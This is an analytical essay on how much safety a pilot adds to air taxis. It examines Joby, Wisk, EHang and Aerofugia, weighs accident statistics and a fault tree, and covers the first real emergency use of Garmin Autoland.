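Joby's automation system, Superpilot, also comes from work on the Caravan. Joby bought the technology from Xwing, which had by then made 250 autonomous flights and more than 500 automated landings. In September 2026 Joby sent a Caravan from Concord, California, to the Outer Banks of North Carolina, with stops in Phoenix, Fort Worth and Shaw Air Force Base in South Carolina. The 3,199-mile total adds up the separate stages, as Case notes in *‘First’ trans-USA autonomous flight*.

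The system handled taxiing, takeoff, navigation and landing, and the safety pilot on board made no control inputs. Joby Aviation's *Joby Autonomous Aircraft Begins Cross-Country Tour* (2026) reports that a second pilot, on the ground, was the pilot in command and could change the flight plan and talk to controllers over the airplane's radios. According to AVweb's *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast*, ground pilots worked from Joby's autonomy headquarters in California and from Shaw, at distances of up to 2,323 miles.

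Szondy (2026), in *Historic first US coast-to-coast autonomous flight completed*, calls the trip fully autonomous, which strictly speaking goes too far. The airplane changed its route to avoid thunderstorms, but the published accounts leave it unclear whether the software or the ground pilot chose the new route. This matters because the staged path leaves decisions about where to go in bad weather to a person until late. A flight with no inputs from the safety pilot can also still involve human decisions, since the ground pilot's changes to the flight plan don't count as control inputs.

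The flight is still good evidence that automation can handle routine flying at different airports, some of them new to the system, with a pilot thousands of miles away. Joby had already run flights over Hawaii and the Pacific from a control station in Guam during a US Air Force exercise in 2025, also with a safety pilot on board. Its Caravans have accumulated more than 400 flights and 800 automated hours. Those hours are enough to find common problems but far too few to detect rare ones. The FAA's draft limit for a single catastrophic failure in a small air taxi was one per 100 million hours.

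Much less of this evidence carries over to eVTOL aircraft. A Caravan has a conventional engine, uses a runway, and can glide if the engine stops. It never hovers or switches from rotor lift to wing lift. It also carries hours of fuel, whereas an air taxi whose pad is blocked may have only minutes of battery power to choose another. Navigation, traffic detection, the command link and the ground pilot's procedures could transfer to Joby's air taxi, but automated transition between rotor and wing lift and automated landing on a small pad would need their own tests. The published accounts of the crossing describe no engine or system failure, so the safety pilot's inactivity is weak evidence of what would have happened after one.

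### Grading the pilot's involvement by route deviation

The staged path needs a rule for when the pilot should step in. The Aerofugia engineers propose one for an aircraft that strays from its planned route, based on how far it strays and for how long:

| Distance from the route | Duration | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 50 m | Less than 10 seconds | Automation corrects it |
| 50 to 200 m | 10 to 30 seconds | Pilot monitors closely and may intervene |
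| More than 200 m, or any distance for more than 30 seconds | | Pilot must become involved promptly |

If a gust pushes an air taxi 30 meters to one side and the computers bring it back in five seconds, the pilot does nothing. If the aircraft is 120 meters off after 20 seconds, the pilot checks whether the correction is working and prepares to act. At 250 meters, the pilot has to decide whether to accept the automation's recovery or choose another course. The pilot would also make decisions at set points in the flight, such as accepting a route, assessing the recovery from a fault, selecting an emergency landing site and managing the approach.

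An advantage of this scheme is that a person doesn't have to respond to every small disturbance. But the thresholds are rough, and the engineers report no tests of them with pilots. The thresholds also don't settle some cases, such as an aircraft that is 100 meters off course after only five seconds. At 20 meters per second, the approach speed in the Aerofugia simulation, an aircraft travels 200 meters in 10 seconds and 600 meters in 30. That may be acceptable in cruise, but during descent to a rooftop, the next building could be 50 meters away. The engineers recognize that margins are smaller near the ground but give the same thresholds for every phase of flight.

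Some failures also develop too fast for any such grading. According to helicopter research the engineers cite, a pilot who loses power at low altitude may have only 1.0 to 1.5 seconds to act. They conclude that the aircraft must remain stable even when the pilot responds late. An air taxi's automation therefore has to handle the fastest emergencies alone from the first day of service, and the pilot can help mainly with those that leave time to think.

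### The objection to the middle steps

Critics say the staged path creates a bad job, because the backup pilot does less and less as the automation improves but must still be ready to take over at any moment. Zach Lovering makes this argument in Acubed's *Why Direct to Autonomy*, which defends developing Vahana, an Airbus air taxi project, without a pilot from the beginning. People who watch for rare events tend to become less attentive, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Lovering expects it to be worse in aircraft than in cars, because hazards are much less frequent in the air. He points to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian when its safety driver, who had been watching passively, did not stop it.

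Lovering also objects to the cost of developing displays, alerts and handover procedures for a pilot the manufacturer later intends to remove. He admits that going directly to autonomy would confine the first aircraft to well-understood routes, and that the gradual path may reach the market sooner.

Supporters of the gradual path have two possible replies. Rose says that aviation "is not going to change to remote piloting overnight" and that automation can prevent many accidents in the meantime. An autopilot can keep the aircraft from stalling or hitting a hillside even when the pilot isn't paying attention. The second reply is that a pilot who makes decisions at set points, as in Aerofugia's scheme, has more to do than wait for a failure, although Aerofugia's engineers don't discuss attention. Air taxi flights are also short, which leaves less time for attention to fade on each one, although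 a pilot might make 20 in a day.

Rose's reply is convincing where the automation is safe enough without the pilot's help, because a distracted pilot then takes away little of the benefit. It is much weaker where the manufacturer relies on the pilot to make up for gaps in the automation, as Aerofugia does when it proposes lighter sensors. The pilot then has to notice an object that the sensors have missed, without an alarm. Set decision points don't help much, because the object can appear between them. Aerofugia's fault tree, a calculation of how failures combine, also assumes that the pilot will respond correctly about 99 times in 100 when the automation fails.

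A manufacturer can avoid much of this difficulty by giving the first aircraft the sensors it would need to fly without a pilot and treating the pilot as an extra safeguard. That would give up some of the weight and cost savings that make the gradual path attractive. If the manufacturer keeps the lighter sensors, safety during the middle steps depends on whether a pilot who has watched uneventful flights all day can still notice a problem and act in time.

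## The case for no pilot on board and a supervisor on the ground

Wisk and EHang build passenger aircraft without a cockpit, so they skip the stage in which an onboard pilot watches the automation and waits to take over. EHang's two-seat EH216-S already has a Chinese type certificate. Wisk is still testing its larger aircraft. By June 2026 it had flown a second test vehicle in hover and at low speed, and planned to test the transition to wing-borne flight next, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Wisk expands autonomous eVTOL testing with second Generation 6 aircraft*.

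### Why Wisk gives the supervisor no flight controls

Wisk's ground supervisors will "not be doing much at all" on a normal flight, Jonathan Lovegren, the company's chief of autonomy and airspace integration, told Aviation Week. They will approve takeoffs, follow the weather and perhaps talk to air traffic controllers. Lovegren considers the light workload necessary because a person who oversees several aircraft can't give much attention to each. But he argues that people are not good at switching suddenly from a relaxed state to demanding work, and Wisk does not want a supervisor "suddenly being a fighter pilot during an emergency".

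Wisk's supervisors can never take manual control. If a critical problem develops in the propulsion or flight systems, the aircraft starts landing automatically without waiting for anyone to respond.

Zach Lovering applied the same reasoning to a backup pilot on board when he argued for building Airbus's Vahana without a pilot. This is a strong reason not to depend on anyone's quick reactions, but it isn't enough to justify leaving the pilot out, because a manufacturer could build an aircraft that handles emergencies by itself and still carry a pilot as an extra safeguard. Wisk also has to show that a person who steps in would do more harm than good, or too little good to justify the cost. Lovegren takes the first view, saying that expecting a person to act in an emergency "introduces more risk", but he gives no figures.

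### Pilot error, pilot supply, payload and cost

Lovegren supports his view by noting that pilot error contributes to a large majority of the accidents tracked by the US National Transportation Safety Board. As ALPA complains, such counts leave out the accidents that pilots prevent. Some human error would also move to the ground, where a fleet manager could plan a flight using an outdated forecast or a supervisor could send a working aircraft to the wrong landing site. Automation is more likely to eliminate errors in handling the aircraft than errors in deciding where it should go.

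The payload argument is strongest for small aircraft. An 80-kilogram pilot would take up about 13% of the EH216-S's maximum takeoff weight of 620 kilograms and one of its two seats, halving the number of fares. In a five-seat aircraft, removing the pilot raises the number of fares from four to five, a gain of 25%. EHang argues in its annual report for 2025 that its compact, lightweight aircraft will be safer, more efficient and more economical than larger piloted ones. The weight advantage is clear, but the roughly 83,000 safe flights in the report, mostly for sightseeing, do not establish the safety advantage, because no piloted air taxi has a comparable record.

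Savings on labor depend on how many aircraft each person oversees. Wisk plans to start with three per supervisor, so each aircraft would need a third of a supervisor's time, plus a share of the other ground staff. China's regulator, the CAAC, requires at least two remote operators for EHang's EH216-S, with observers as needed, according to its *Type Certificate Data Sheet* (2023), while a piloted air taxi would need one pilot. Still, Soha's *Taxi bay Trung Quốc sắp thử ở Hà Nội* reports that EHang's operating chief said an introductory fare of 299 yuan, about $43, would roughly cover the cost of a flight. That fare is for sightseeing, and in August 2026 the Hefei site was still flying mainly invited guests.

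Pilots may also be scarce. *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) reports that NASA cites costs and limits on the pilot workforce as reasons to study remote supervision. Wisk's *Creating a New Role in Aviation* adds that the supervisor's job could be open to people who cannot meet the medical requirements for airline pilots, such as some wheelchair users. But Wisk also asks whether supervisors will need to be commercial pilots, air traffic controllers or both. If the FAA required a commercial pilot's license, Wisk would recruit from much the same pool as its competitors, although it would need fewer people.

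Finally, Lovegren argues that Joby and Archer can't simply remove the controls from a piloted aircraft one day, because an aircraft without a pilot has to meet different standards and go through a new certification program. He expects them to reach their first flights sooner but take much longer to become profitable at scale. Reliable Robotics' plan suggests that he overstates the difficulty, since the company hopes to make an existing airplane remotely piloted through two supplemental certificates. However, the converted Caravan will still have a cockpit, so it won't save the space and weight that Wisk does by leaving one out.

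### How a Wisk flight would work

Wisk and its parent company set out their plan in Boeing's *Concept of Operations for Uncrewed Urban Air Mobility* (2023). They expect air taxis to carry pilots until about 2028 and describe supervised flights for the period from 2028 to 2032. A flight would run as follows:

1. The fleet manager, who also acts as dispatcher, plans the route, timing, energy use and alternate landing sites. The manager reserves the landing pads and files the flight plan with air traffic control.
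2. The supervisor accepts or rejects the plan. On accepting it, the supervisor becomes responsible for the flight, has the final say on changes to the plan and uploads it to the aircraft.
3. Ground crew check the aircraft and its battery, because the supervisor is not there to inspect them.
4. The supervisor obtains clearance for the whole flight and authorizes takeoff. The aircraft then takes off by itself within the agreed time window.
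5. In cruise, the aircraft follows a published route. Software compares its progress with the plan and alerts the supervisor to large deviations. Boeing gives this task to software because people are "poor at simple monitoring functions".
6. Before landing, the supervisor, the vertiport manager and air traffic controllers confirm that the pad and the airspace are clear. If the aircraft can't land, the supervisor decides whether it should hold, arrive later or divert.
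7. The aircraft lands and switches off its motors. The supervisor remains responsible until the final report is in and the command link is closed.

The fleet manager looks after the whole network. If a storm closes part of a route, the manager replans the affected flights, and each supervisor approves the changes before they go to the aircraft. Other staff on the ground talk to the passengers, who have a help button.

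Controllers would speak to the supervisor much as they now speak to a pilot. Where controllers can use an internet voice network, the two would talk over it directly. Elsewhere, the supervisor's voice would travel over the command link to the aircraft, whose radio would relay it to the controllers. Boeing expects standing agreements and fixed routes to make most calls unnecessary. It concedes that a supervisor overseeing three aircraft could receive instructions from more than one controller at once, and suggests aids such as a single button that acknowledges an instruction and carries it out.

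### What the supervisor can command

The supervisor's authority depends on the task. Nobody on the ground can intervene in the control loop that keeps the aircraft stable. The aircraft carries out urgent maneuvers to avoid a midair collision without the supervisor's approval, which might come too late. In other emergencies, such as a propulsion failure or the loss of GPS, the automation starts a preprogrammed response and notifies the supervisor, who can override it.

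Wisk lists three main commands, which let the supervisor send the aircraft to another landing site, redirect it in response to air traffic control, or order an immediate precautionary landing. The approach procedures include missed-approach paths, which take an aircraft safely away from a landing it cannot complete.

Boeing adds that the supervisor can enter a heading and altitude, much as a pilot does with an autopilot. If an air traffic controller wants the aircraft to turn east and climb to 2,000 feet, the supervisor enters both values, and the computers decide how to bank, how fast to climb and how much power each rotor needs. The supervisor can direct where the aircraft goes but can't make the quick corrections that hand flying requires.

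Wisk has tested the supervisor's displays with both pilots and non-pilots but has not published the detailed results. Wisk says its work in Texas under the FAA's integration program should also help define the supervisor's role, which indicates that much of the job is still unsettled.

### When the command link fails

If the command link drops, the aircraft first tries to reconnect. If that fails, it sets its transponder, which identifies it on controllers' screens, to 7400, the code for a lost link. It then continues along the route controllers last cleared. The supervisor contacts the controllers by a separate channel, which is essential because the supervisor's normal radio connection may run through the failed link. The supervisor confirms that the aircraft is transmitting the code, and the controllers begin their own lost-link procedures.

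Boeing treats the loss of the link as an inconvenience and not as an emergency. Continuing as planned has a clear advantage over an improvised landing, because controllers know where the aircraft will go and can keep other traffic away. But until the link returns, the supervisor can't override anything. If a second failure makes the destination unreachable, the aircraft has to pick an alternative on its own. Boeing describes three kinds:

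- another vertiport with spare capacity
- an emergency landing zone along the route, with navigation and communications coverage and automated monitoring of whether it is free
- an unsecured site that someone has surveyed in advance and where people are unlikely to be, such as a golf course

The weak point is that the supervisor can't tell the aircraft about anything that changes after the link drops. If a vehicle breaks down on the destination pad, for example, the aircraft would have to detect it with its own sensors or receive a warning through another connection. Boeing assumes that the onboard automation will be able to complete flights safely without the link, but Wisk still has to demonstrate this. In November 2026, Wisk opened a test pad in Hollister, California, for low-visibility navigation and landings without GPS (AIN, *Wisk Opens Vertiport for Autonomous eVTOL Testing*, 2026).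 A lawsuit alleges that Wisk cut short software tests the FAA required (Popa, *Boeing's autonomous air taxi subsidiary faces a whistleblower lawsuit*, 2026).

### EHang's remote crew

EHang relies on automation for normal flight but gives people on the ground more control. The EH216-S flies a preset route and has no control stick, so passengers can't steer it, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Taksówki bez kierowców to dopiero początek. Chiny testują autonomiczne loty*. EHang says in a presentation on the website of Japan's transport ministry that its command center can step in immediately in an emergency.

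The CAAC's design requirements, available in English as ICAO's *Special Conditions for EHang EH216-S Unmanned Aircraft System* (2022), provide for "manual flight" by the remote crew. The computers must keep any manual command within safe limits. The crew must also be able to see and talk to the passengers.

In other respects, the requirements follow the same principle as Wisk's design. After a propulsion failure, the remaining motors must be able to keep working without immediate action by the crew. The flight controls must work without the command link. If the link drops, the aircraft must reconnect automatically and, until it does, fly independently and respond to its own condition. The requirements leave the exact response for each situation to the flight manual, whereas Boeing specifies that the aircraft will normally continue with its cleared plan.

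The two companies' operating conditions differ much more. The table compares Wisk's planned service with the conditions in the EH216-S's original 2023 certificate:

| | Wisk, planned | EHang EH216-S, 2023 certificate |
|---|---|---|
| People in control | One supervisor for up to three aircraft | At least two remote operators |
| Command link | Dedicated aviation radios, using ground stations or satellites | Mobile phone network |
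| Airspace | Shared with other aircraft, including near major airports | Reserved for the flight, over sparsely populated areas |
| Usual or maximum height above ground | 1,200 to 4,000 feet | 120 meters (about 400 feet) |
| Light and weather | Day and night, including in cloud | Daylight only; no rain, snow or dense fog |
| Distance from the crew | Beyond sight | Within sight |

Several of the Chinese limits remain. EHang's annual report, published in May 2026, still listed restrictions to daytime flight in segregated, uncontrolled airspace over sparsely populated areas, according to Webull's *EHang publishes 2025 annual report on Form 20-F* (2026). Demonstrations abroad can be just as limited. In November, an EH216-S in Yamanashi, Japan, carried one passenger 380 meters along a runway, then flew 1,800 meters above a river with nobody on board, according to Africanews' *Japan* (2026).

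These conditions help explain why EHang can allow manual flight. Two operators who can see a single slow aircraft may be able to guide it down by hand, but a Wisk supervisor with three aircraft many miles away would have little chance of doing so. The conditions also limit what EHang's record can show about Wisk's plan. EHang has shown that a pilotless aircraft can carry passengers over short, protected routes, but its EH216-S has not had to fit in with the traffic around a major airport.

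### Situations nobody planned for

Critics object that the designers of a pilotless aircraft must anticipate every situation in which a pilot would have improvised. Wisk says its decision-making software has "predictable, deterministic outcomes", meaning that the same inputs always produce the same response. This makes the software easier to check, but it also limits the aircraft to responses that engineers have prepared. Suppose an aircraft has lost its link to the ground and its battery is failing, and the nearest emergency site is a golf course that is hosting a concert. A pilot might land in an empty parking lot that isn't in any database. The aircraft would have to recognize the crowd and find another site in its database.

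Wisk replies that it has kept a person for such cases. The aircraft handles frequent and urgent tasks so that the human can concentrate on rare, complex ones. This is hard to reconcile with Lovegren's statement that Wisk does not expect the person to step in during an emergency. The two positions are compatible only if the supervisor's decisions can wait a little. A supervisor could reasonably be asked to choose between two open vertiports with ten minutes of battery power left, but not to handle the golf course case, where the link is down and time is short.

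Boeing's plan also tries to reduce the need to improvise. Aircraft will fly fixed routes with surveyed landing sites, and software will check continuously that the battery can get them to one. To land automatically, the computers need only detect that something is seriously wrong and that a safe site is within reach, even if they don't understand the fault. A passenger who smells smoke that the sensors have missed can press the help button, which connects them to staff on the ground and can start an emergency procedure.

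This is a better answer than relying on the supervisor, and it probably covers most failures of the aircraft itself. It is less convincing when the landing site is the problem, or when the sensors miss a problem and nobody on board notices it. Boeing also expects accurate battery monitoring to justify energy reserves smaller than the 45 minutes required by current instrument flight rules, which ALPA wants to keep. A smaller reserve makes short electric flights more practical but leaves less time to find another landing site if the prepared ones are unusable.

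## How much safety a pilot adds

Carrying a pilot is safer if pilots prevent more accidents than they cause. Each side cites a statistic about only one part of that comparison. Companies that automate flying say that people cause about 80% of accidents. Defenders of pilots cite a US review of serious incidents in which equipment had often failed and the crew often had no checklist for the failure.

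### The claim that people cause 80% of accidents

Matthew George runs Merlin Labs, which is developing software to fly existing airplanes. In CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes*, he says "eighty percent of accidents in aviation are still caused by human error". The story gives no source for the number. A 2013 FAA research slide lists pilot error as a primary factor in 66% to 75% of all accidents.

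Some of the difference may come from definitions, because "human error" also covers mistakes by mechanics, controllers and others on the ground. In February 2000, a British Airways Boeing 747 pitched up sharply during its descent and 12 people were hurt. Investigators blamed mechanics who had not reconnected part of the system that sets how heavy the pilot's controls feel. The autopilot was on when the airplane pitched up. The pilot switched it off, leveled the airplane and landed normally. This accident counts as human error, but removing the pilot would have removed the person who brought the airplane back under control.

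Accidents also tend to have several causes. The National Academies describe them as chains of events in which removing one link may prevent the accident. In January 2007, an Adam Air Boeing 737 crashed off Sulawesi after a navigation unit malfunctioned. Both pilots were so occupied with the fault that they did not notice the airplane banking and descending. Automation might have kept the wings level, but it would also have had to handle the faulty unit. The crash can fairly be counted as pilot error, but the airplane would not necessarily have been safe without pilots.

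The larger problem is the one ALPA raises, that accident counts leave out the flights pilots saved. The number of accidents without pilots would be roughly:

accidents now − E + R + N

E is the number of pilot-error accidents that automation would avoid, R is the number of emergencies that pilots now handle safely but automation would not, and N is the number of new accidents that automation would cause. The 80% figure is at best an upper limit for E and does not measure R or N.

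Suppose there are 100 accidents, 80 of them due to pilot error, and automation would avoid all 80 without causing any new ones. Suppose also that pilots rescued 1,000 other flights in the same period. If automation could rescue 950 of those, the total would fall to 70 accidents. If it could rescue only 900, the total would rise to 120. Automation would need to rescue at least 920 of the 1,000 to match the pilots. But if pilots had rescued only 100 flights, automation would need to rescue just 20 of them. Whether automation would reduce accidents depends on these rescue numbers, which are invented here because nobody knows the real ones.

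George told CNN that Merlin wants to put AI "alongside human pilots", and he does not use the figure to argue for removing pilots soon. On the reporter's flight, a test pilot approved a turn before the airplane made it. The 80% figure is more relevant to this use of AI, because a system that catches pilots' mistakes can reduce E while the pilot stays available for rescues.

### What the 2013 review found about rescues

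The main evidence on rescues comes from the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG*, which a working group of regulators, companies and researchers completed in 2013. The group studied how airline crews use automation and reviewed 26 accidents and 20 "major incidents", meaning events that a formal board investigated but that did not qualify as accidents.

Neogi and colleagues use this review to support their view that people provide most of aviation's resilience. They write that equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of the major incidents, and that no checklist or procedure existed for the malfunction in over 45% of "those cases". The first figure matches a bar chart in the original review. The review covered only 20 major incidents, so 55% is 11 of them.

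The second figure is harder to interpret because it's unclear which total it refers to. It means about five incidents if it is a share of the 11 malfunctions, or nine or ten if it is a share of all 20 major incidents, which is how the working group normally calculated its percentages. Either way, one or two different incidents would change the figure noticeably.

The sample was also unusual because, as the working group warns, boards opened many of these investigations in response to unexpected failures. A high share of such failures is therefore unsurprising. Some major incidents were also not rescues. The crew of a Martinair Boeing 767 did rescue their flight in 1996, landing safely in Boston with 202 people on board after a loose battery connection caused numerous electrical failures. But in 2001, a JetBlue crew let the automation steer an Airbus A320 after landing on a snow-covered runway,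 a use that nobody had demonstrated, and the airplane ran off the side. Investigators attributed this to the pilot's decision.

The two percentages describe what went wrong in 20 selected incidents and don't measure how often pilots rescue flights. They do show that certified airliners have had failures that no checklist covered. In one 2005 example, the software on a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 accepted data from an accelerometer already known to be faulty, and the crew had no written instructions for the upset that followed.

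In the same review, however, over 60% of the 26 accidents involved pilot errors in handling the airplane or its controls, and almost 60% involved a failure to check entries or the other pilot's actions. These shares are probably higher than in accidents generally, because the working group selected accidents that involved managing the flight path.

All the crews had two pilots, which makes the findings harder to apply to air taxis. Misunderstandings between pilots were common in the accidents. A single pilot avoids that problem but has nobody to catch a wrong entry.

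### What pilots do on ordinary flights

The review also used data from 9,155 ordinary airline flights around the world, on which trained observers recorded the problems crews faced and how they dealt with them. Aircraft malfunctions were a threat on 20% of the flights and bad weather on almost 60%. Only one flight in ten went exactly as the crew had planned it and entered it into the computer.

This is the closest thing to a count of pilots' interventions, but most of them were probably not rescues. An automated aircraft could also accept a new route or fly around a storm. The observers' weather category did not separate light turbulence from a dangerous storm.

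Malfunctions were a factor in 15% of the accidents but a threat on 20% of ordinary flights. The accident figure is probably lower because investigators listed a malfunction only if it had contributed to the crash, while observers on ordinary flights recorded small faults as well as large ones. The difference is therefore not good evidence that a malfunction makes an accident less likely. The figures are still consistent with the working group's conclusion that crews routinely manage malfunctions, but they don't show how many of the flights with malfunctions would have crashed without their crews.

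A rescue can also be hard to tell from a risk that turned out well. An approach is unstabilized if the airplane is, for example, too fast or too high shortly before landing. The standard advice is to break off and try again, but crews did so in only 3% of such approaches. In 87% they landed within all limits, and in the other 10% they landed safely but exceeded a limit, for example by touching down slightly long. Analysts might disagree about whether the 87% were skilled recoveries or poor decisions that happened to end safely.

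Pilots do some work only because designers expected a pilot to do it. For example, some of the holding patterns stored in flight computers are wrong, and crews are supposed to check them. An aircraft without a pilot would need a better database, but building one is an ordinary engineering task. Counting every such check as a contribution to safety would therefore overstate what a pilot adds to an aircraft designed to fly without one.

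There appears to be no later count that separates real rescues from routine adjustments, and Neogi and colleagues were still using the 2013 figures in 2025. Voluntary incident reports are no substitute, because pilots choose which events to report. The working group itself warned against using the number of such reports to measure how often something happens.

### Aerofugia's fault tree

*The Necessity of a Human Pilot in eVTOL* applies a fault tree to Aerofugia's AE200 to estimate the pilot's contribution to safety directly. All four authors are Aerofugia engineers but declare no conflict of interest.

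The AE200 has eight motors and can stay in the air after losing one. Each motor has two sets of windings, and if one set fails, the other still provides about 75% of normal thrust. The dangerous case is therefore a motor failing just as the automation loses its ability to detect the failure and rebalance the other motors.

The engineers assume that in a busy city this combination would occur about once in a million flight hours (10⁻⁶). The pilot would then have to switch off the failed motor and steady the aircraft with the control stick. They assume that the pilot would fail to do this once in 100 cases (10⁻²). Multiplying the two gives the rate at which both the automation and the pilot fail:

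10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸ per flight hour

This is exactly the engineers' target of one in 100 million hours. They attribute the target to the European rules, although Europe's limit for air taxis with paying passengers is ten times stricter. The result depends heavily on the pilot:

| How often the pilot fails | Both fail, per flight hour | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 cases | 10⁻⁹ | 10 times better |
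| 1 in 100 cases (Aerofugia's assumption) | 10⁻⁸ | Just meets it |
| 1 in 10 cases | 10⁻⁷ | 10 times worse |
| Every time, or no pilot on board | 10⁻⁶ | 100 times worse |

Aerofugia's engineers call the figure of one in 100 conservative because it is at the upper end of the range in standard methods for estimating human error. One of those methods comes from a handbook written mainly for nuclear power plants, and the engineers acknowledge that no comparable data exist for eVTOL pilots.

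Their own breakdown casts doubt on the assumption. They divide the pilot's 1% failure rate equally among four mistakes, allowing 0.25% for each. The mistakes are not using the motor switch, using it wrongly, not correcting with the stick, and correcting wrongly. They then report that people in complex conditions may omit a necessary action in up to 1% of cases, four times the allowance, yet conclude that the values stay within it. If the pilot had a 1% chance of omitting each of the two actions, the total failure rate would be about 2%. The calculation had no margin, so the result would miss the target, though only by a factor of two.

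A more serious problem is that the engineers treat the two failures as independent, so the pilot is as likely to succeed when the automation has failed as at any other time. They call this a simplification, but some failures in their own fault tree would affect the automation and the pilot together. For example, losing fault information could leave the pilot not knowing which of eight motors to switch off. If commands from the flight control computer are lost, moving the stick might not help, because it works through the flight control computers too.

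Suppose that in one case out of ten, the fault that disables the automation also makes it impossible for the pilot to respond. In the other nine, the pilot fails 1% of the time as before. The pilot's overall failure rate is then:

(0.1 × 1) + (0.9 × 0.01) = 0.109

The combined rate becomes about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, 11 times the target. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but even a modest overlap between the failures removes most of the benefit. Time pressure or a long period of only watching the automation could also make the pilot less reliable.

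The paper's second fault tree, for an AE200 without a pilot's help, also gives 10⁻⁸. The tree without a pilot assumes normal conditions, while the tree with one assumes a crowded city, where the engineers raise the failure rate a hundredfold, so the matching results don't show that a pilot makes no difference. The engineers measured neither that increase nor the 10⁻⁸ in the tree without a pilot. For the 10⁻⁸, they started from the target, divided it among the parts and checked against reliability handbooks that the resulting rates looked reasonable.

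A fair comparison would use the same conditions for both aircraft. In the crowded city, the aircraft without a pilot would fail at 10⁻⁶ and the one with a pilot at 10⁻⁸, so the pilot would make the aircraft 100 times safer. This factor of 100 comes entirely from the assumption that the pilot fails once in 100 cases. An extra backup computer that failed independently once in 100 cases would have the same effect.

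The fault tree helps show what a pilot would have to achieve. Aerofugia's engineers present it as a rough aid to early design, not proof for certification, and they concede that designers are not normally supposed to rely on the pilot to meet a safety target. A regulator would probably ask Aerofugia to improve the automation first.

### Aerofugia's drone simulation

The drone simulation, in which 18 of 10,000 runs ended in a collision, has similar limits. Each run covered 50 seconds, during which the air taxi descended from 150 to 50 meters while moving forward at 20 meters per second. A drone flew through the same area at about 10 meters per second in a random direction.

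The collision rate of 0.18% applies only to descents in which an uncontrolled drone is already nearby. If such a drone were nearby on one descent in 10,000, there would be about one collision in 5.6 million flights, and if it were one descent in 100, about one in 56,000. The engineers do not estimate how often a drone would be nearby. The 0.18% is also based on only 18 collisions, so the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.11% to 0.28% due to chance alone.

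The 10-meter threshold also makes this rate higher than the rate of actual contact. The engineers describe a 3-degree descent, but the speeds they give produce a slope of almost 6 degrees. At 3 degrees, the descent would have taken about 95 seconds, giving the drone nearly twice as long to get in the way.

These faults are minor compared with the model's lack of a pilot. To measure what a pilot adds, the engineers would have to run the same encounters with no response, with an automatic avoidance system, with a pilot, and with both. A drone and an air taxi flying straight at each other at these speeds would close a 200-meter gap in less than seven seconds. A pilot would have to spot the drone, judge its path and turn within that time.

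Aerofugia's engineers support the simulation with Chinese accident and incident records from 2017 to 2021. These include 57 cases involving unauthorized or uncontrolled drones and seven aircraft destroyed by hitting power lines. The records show that low-level flying is hazardous, but they come from conventional airplanes and helicopters with pilots on board, who did not prevent the seven power line collisions. The records cannot show how many other collisions pilots avoided.

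### When the only pilot collapses

A lone pilot can also fail, for example by fainting or having a heart attack, and the machine is then the backup. Suppose, using an invented rate, that this happened once every million flight hours. Without a backup, it would cause one crash every million hours. An automatic landing system that worked 99 times out of 100 would reduce that to one every 100 million hours. The same system could not replace the pilot, because it would fail on one landing in every 100. An emergency system that is good enough for a piloted air taxi is therefore far less reliable than the automation Wisk needs.

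Such systems already exist for conventional airplanes. The FAA first approved Garmin's Autoland in 2020, and more than 1,700 aircraft now have it, according to King Air magazine. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button. It also starts by itself if the pilot has not touched anything for a certain time, or if the cabin loses pressure. It then chooses an airport, flies there, announces the emergency by radio, lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines.

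AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) describes the first use of Garmin Autoland in a real emergency, on December 20, 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers had left Aspen, Colorado, and was climbing through 23,000 feet when it rapidly lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland started automatically. It flew the plane to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed safely.

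The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, says neither pilot was incapacitated, although Autoland's recorded voice announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio and an early ABC News report quoted an FAA statement that the pilot had lost contact with controllers. The pilots were flying in cloud and icing over mountains and did not know why the pressure had dropped, so they decided to leave Autoland on and watch it, ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

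Both the automation and the pilots' judgment succeeded in this landing. It showed that the system can handle a real emergency from start to finish in difficult weather, but it did not test what would happen if nobody could step in. The company that installed the system called it "operational and proven", but a single success is weak evidence of reliability. A system that failed half the time would have a 50% chance of succeeding on its first use. Establishing with 95% confidence, from emergencies alone, that the system works at least 99% of the time would take about 299 successes without a failure. Certification tests add evidence, but they cannot reproduce every emergency.

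An air taxi version of Autoland would also face different conditions. At one point Autoland announced that it would land in 19 minutes, and an air taxi near the end of its trip might not have that much battery power left. Controllers also closed the airport to other traffic, which would be more disruptive at a busy vertiport. Air taxis fly too low to need a pressurized cabin, so the system would need another way to detect that the pilot had collapsed. An inactivity timer works poorly when the automation is flying, because a healthy pilot may not touch the controls for several minutes. The system might have to prompt the pilot to press a button now and then, or rely on a passenger to notice.

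### The data that would settle the question

Comparing accident rates would be the most direct test, but fatal accidents are so rare that it could take years. Researchers could get a useful answer sooner from records of pilots' interventions. In Aerofugia's imagined city, 500 air taxis make 10,000 flights a day. If pilots stepped in on one flight in 1,000, there would be ten cases a day, or about 3,650 a year.

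For each pilot intervention, investigators would need the sensor data, what the pilot did, and what the automation was about to do. They could then replay the situation in a simulator without the pilot's input to judge whether the pilot prevented a crash, made a safe situation worse, or stepped in when the automation would have coped on its own. Subtracting the crashes pilots caused from those they prevented would give a first estimate of their net contribution to safety. Investigators would also have to look for emergencies in which the pilot should have acted but did not, since a list of interventions would omit them.

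The simulator would be least reliable for events its designers had not imagined, which is where the unions expect pilots to help most. To cover part of this gap, researchers could test automation alone and pilots working with automation on the same unfamiliar emergencies. People outside the company could choose the emergencies so that engineers could not prepare the software for them. Operators would also need to record how often pilots become incapacitated and how often the emergency landing system works.

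The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group recommended in 2013 that the industry monitor both the good and bad effects of human performance when it introduces new technology. Joby and Reliable Robotics could now monitor these effects with their safety pilots. EHang could provide data for comparison, because its passengers already fly without a pilot on board. A public list of every fault on those flights, and how the aircraft and ground crew responded, would be more informative than a count of safe flights.

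## Whether a person who mostly monitors can take over in time

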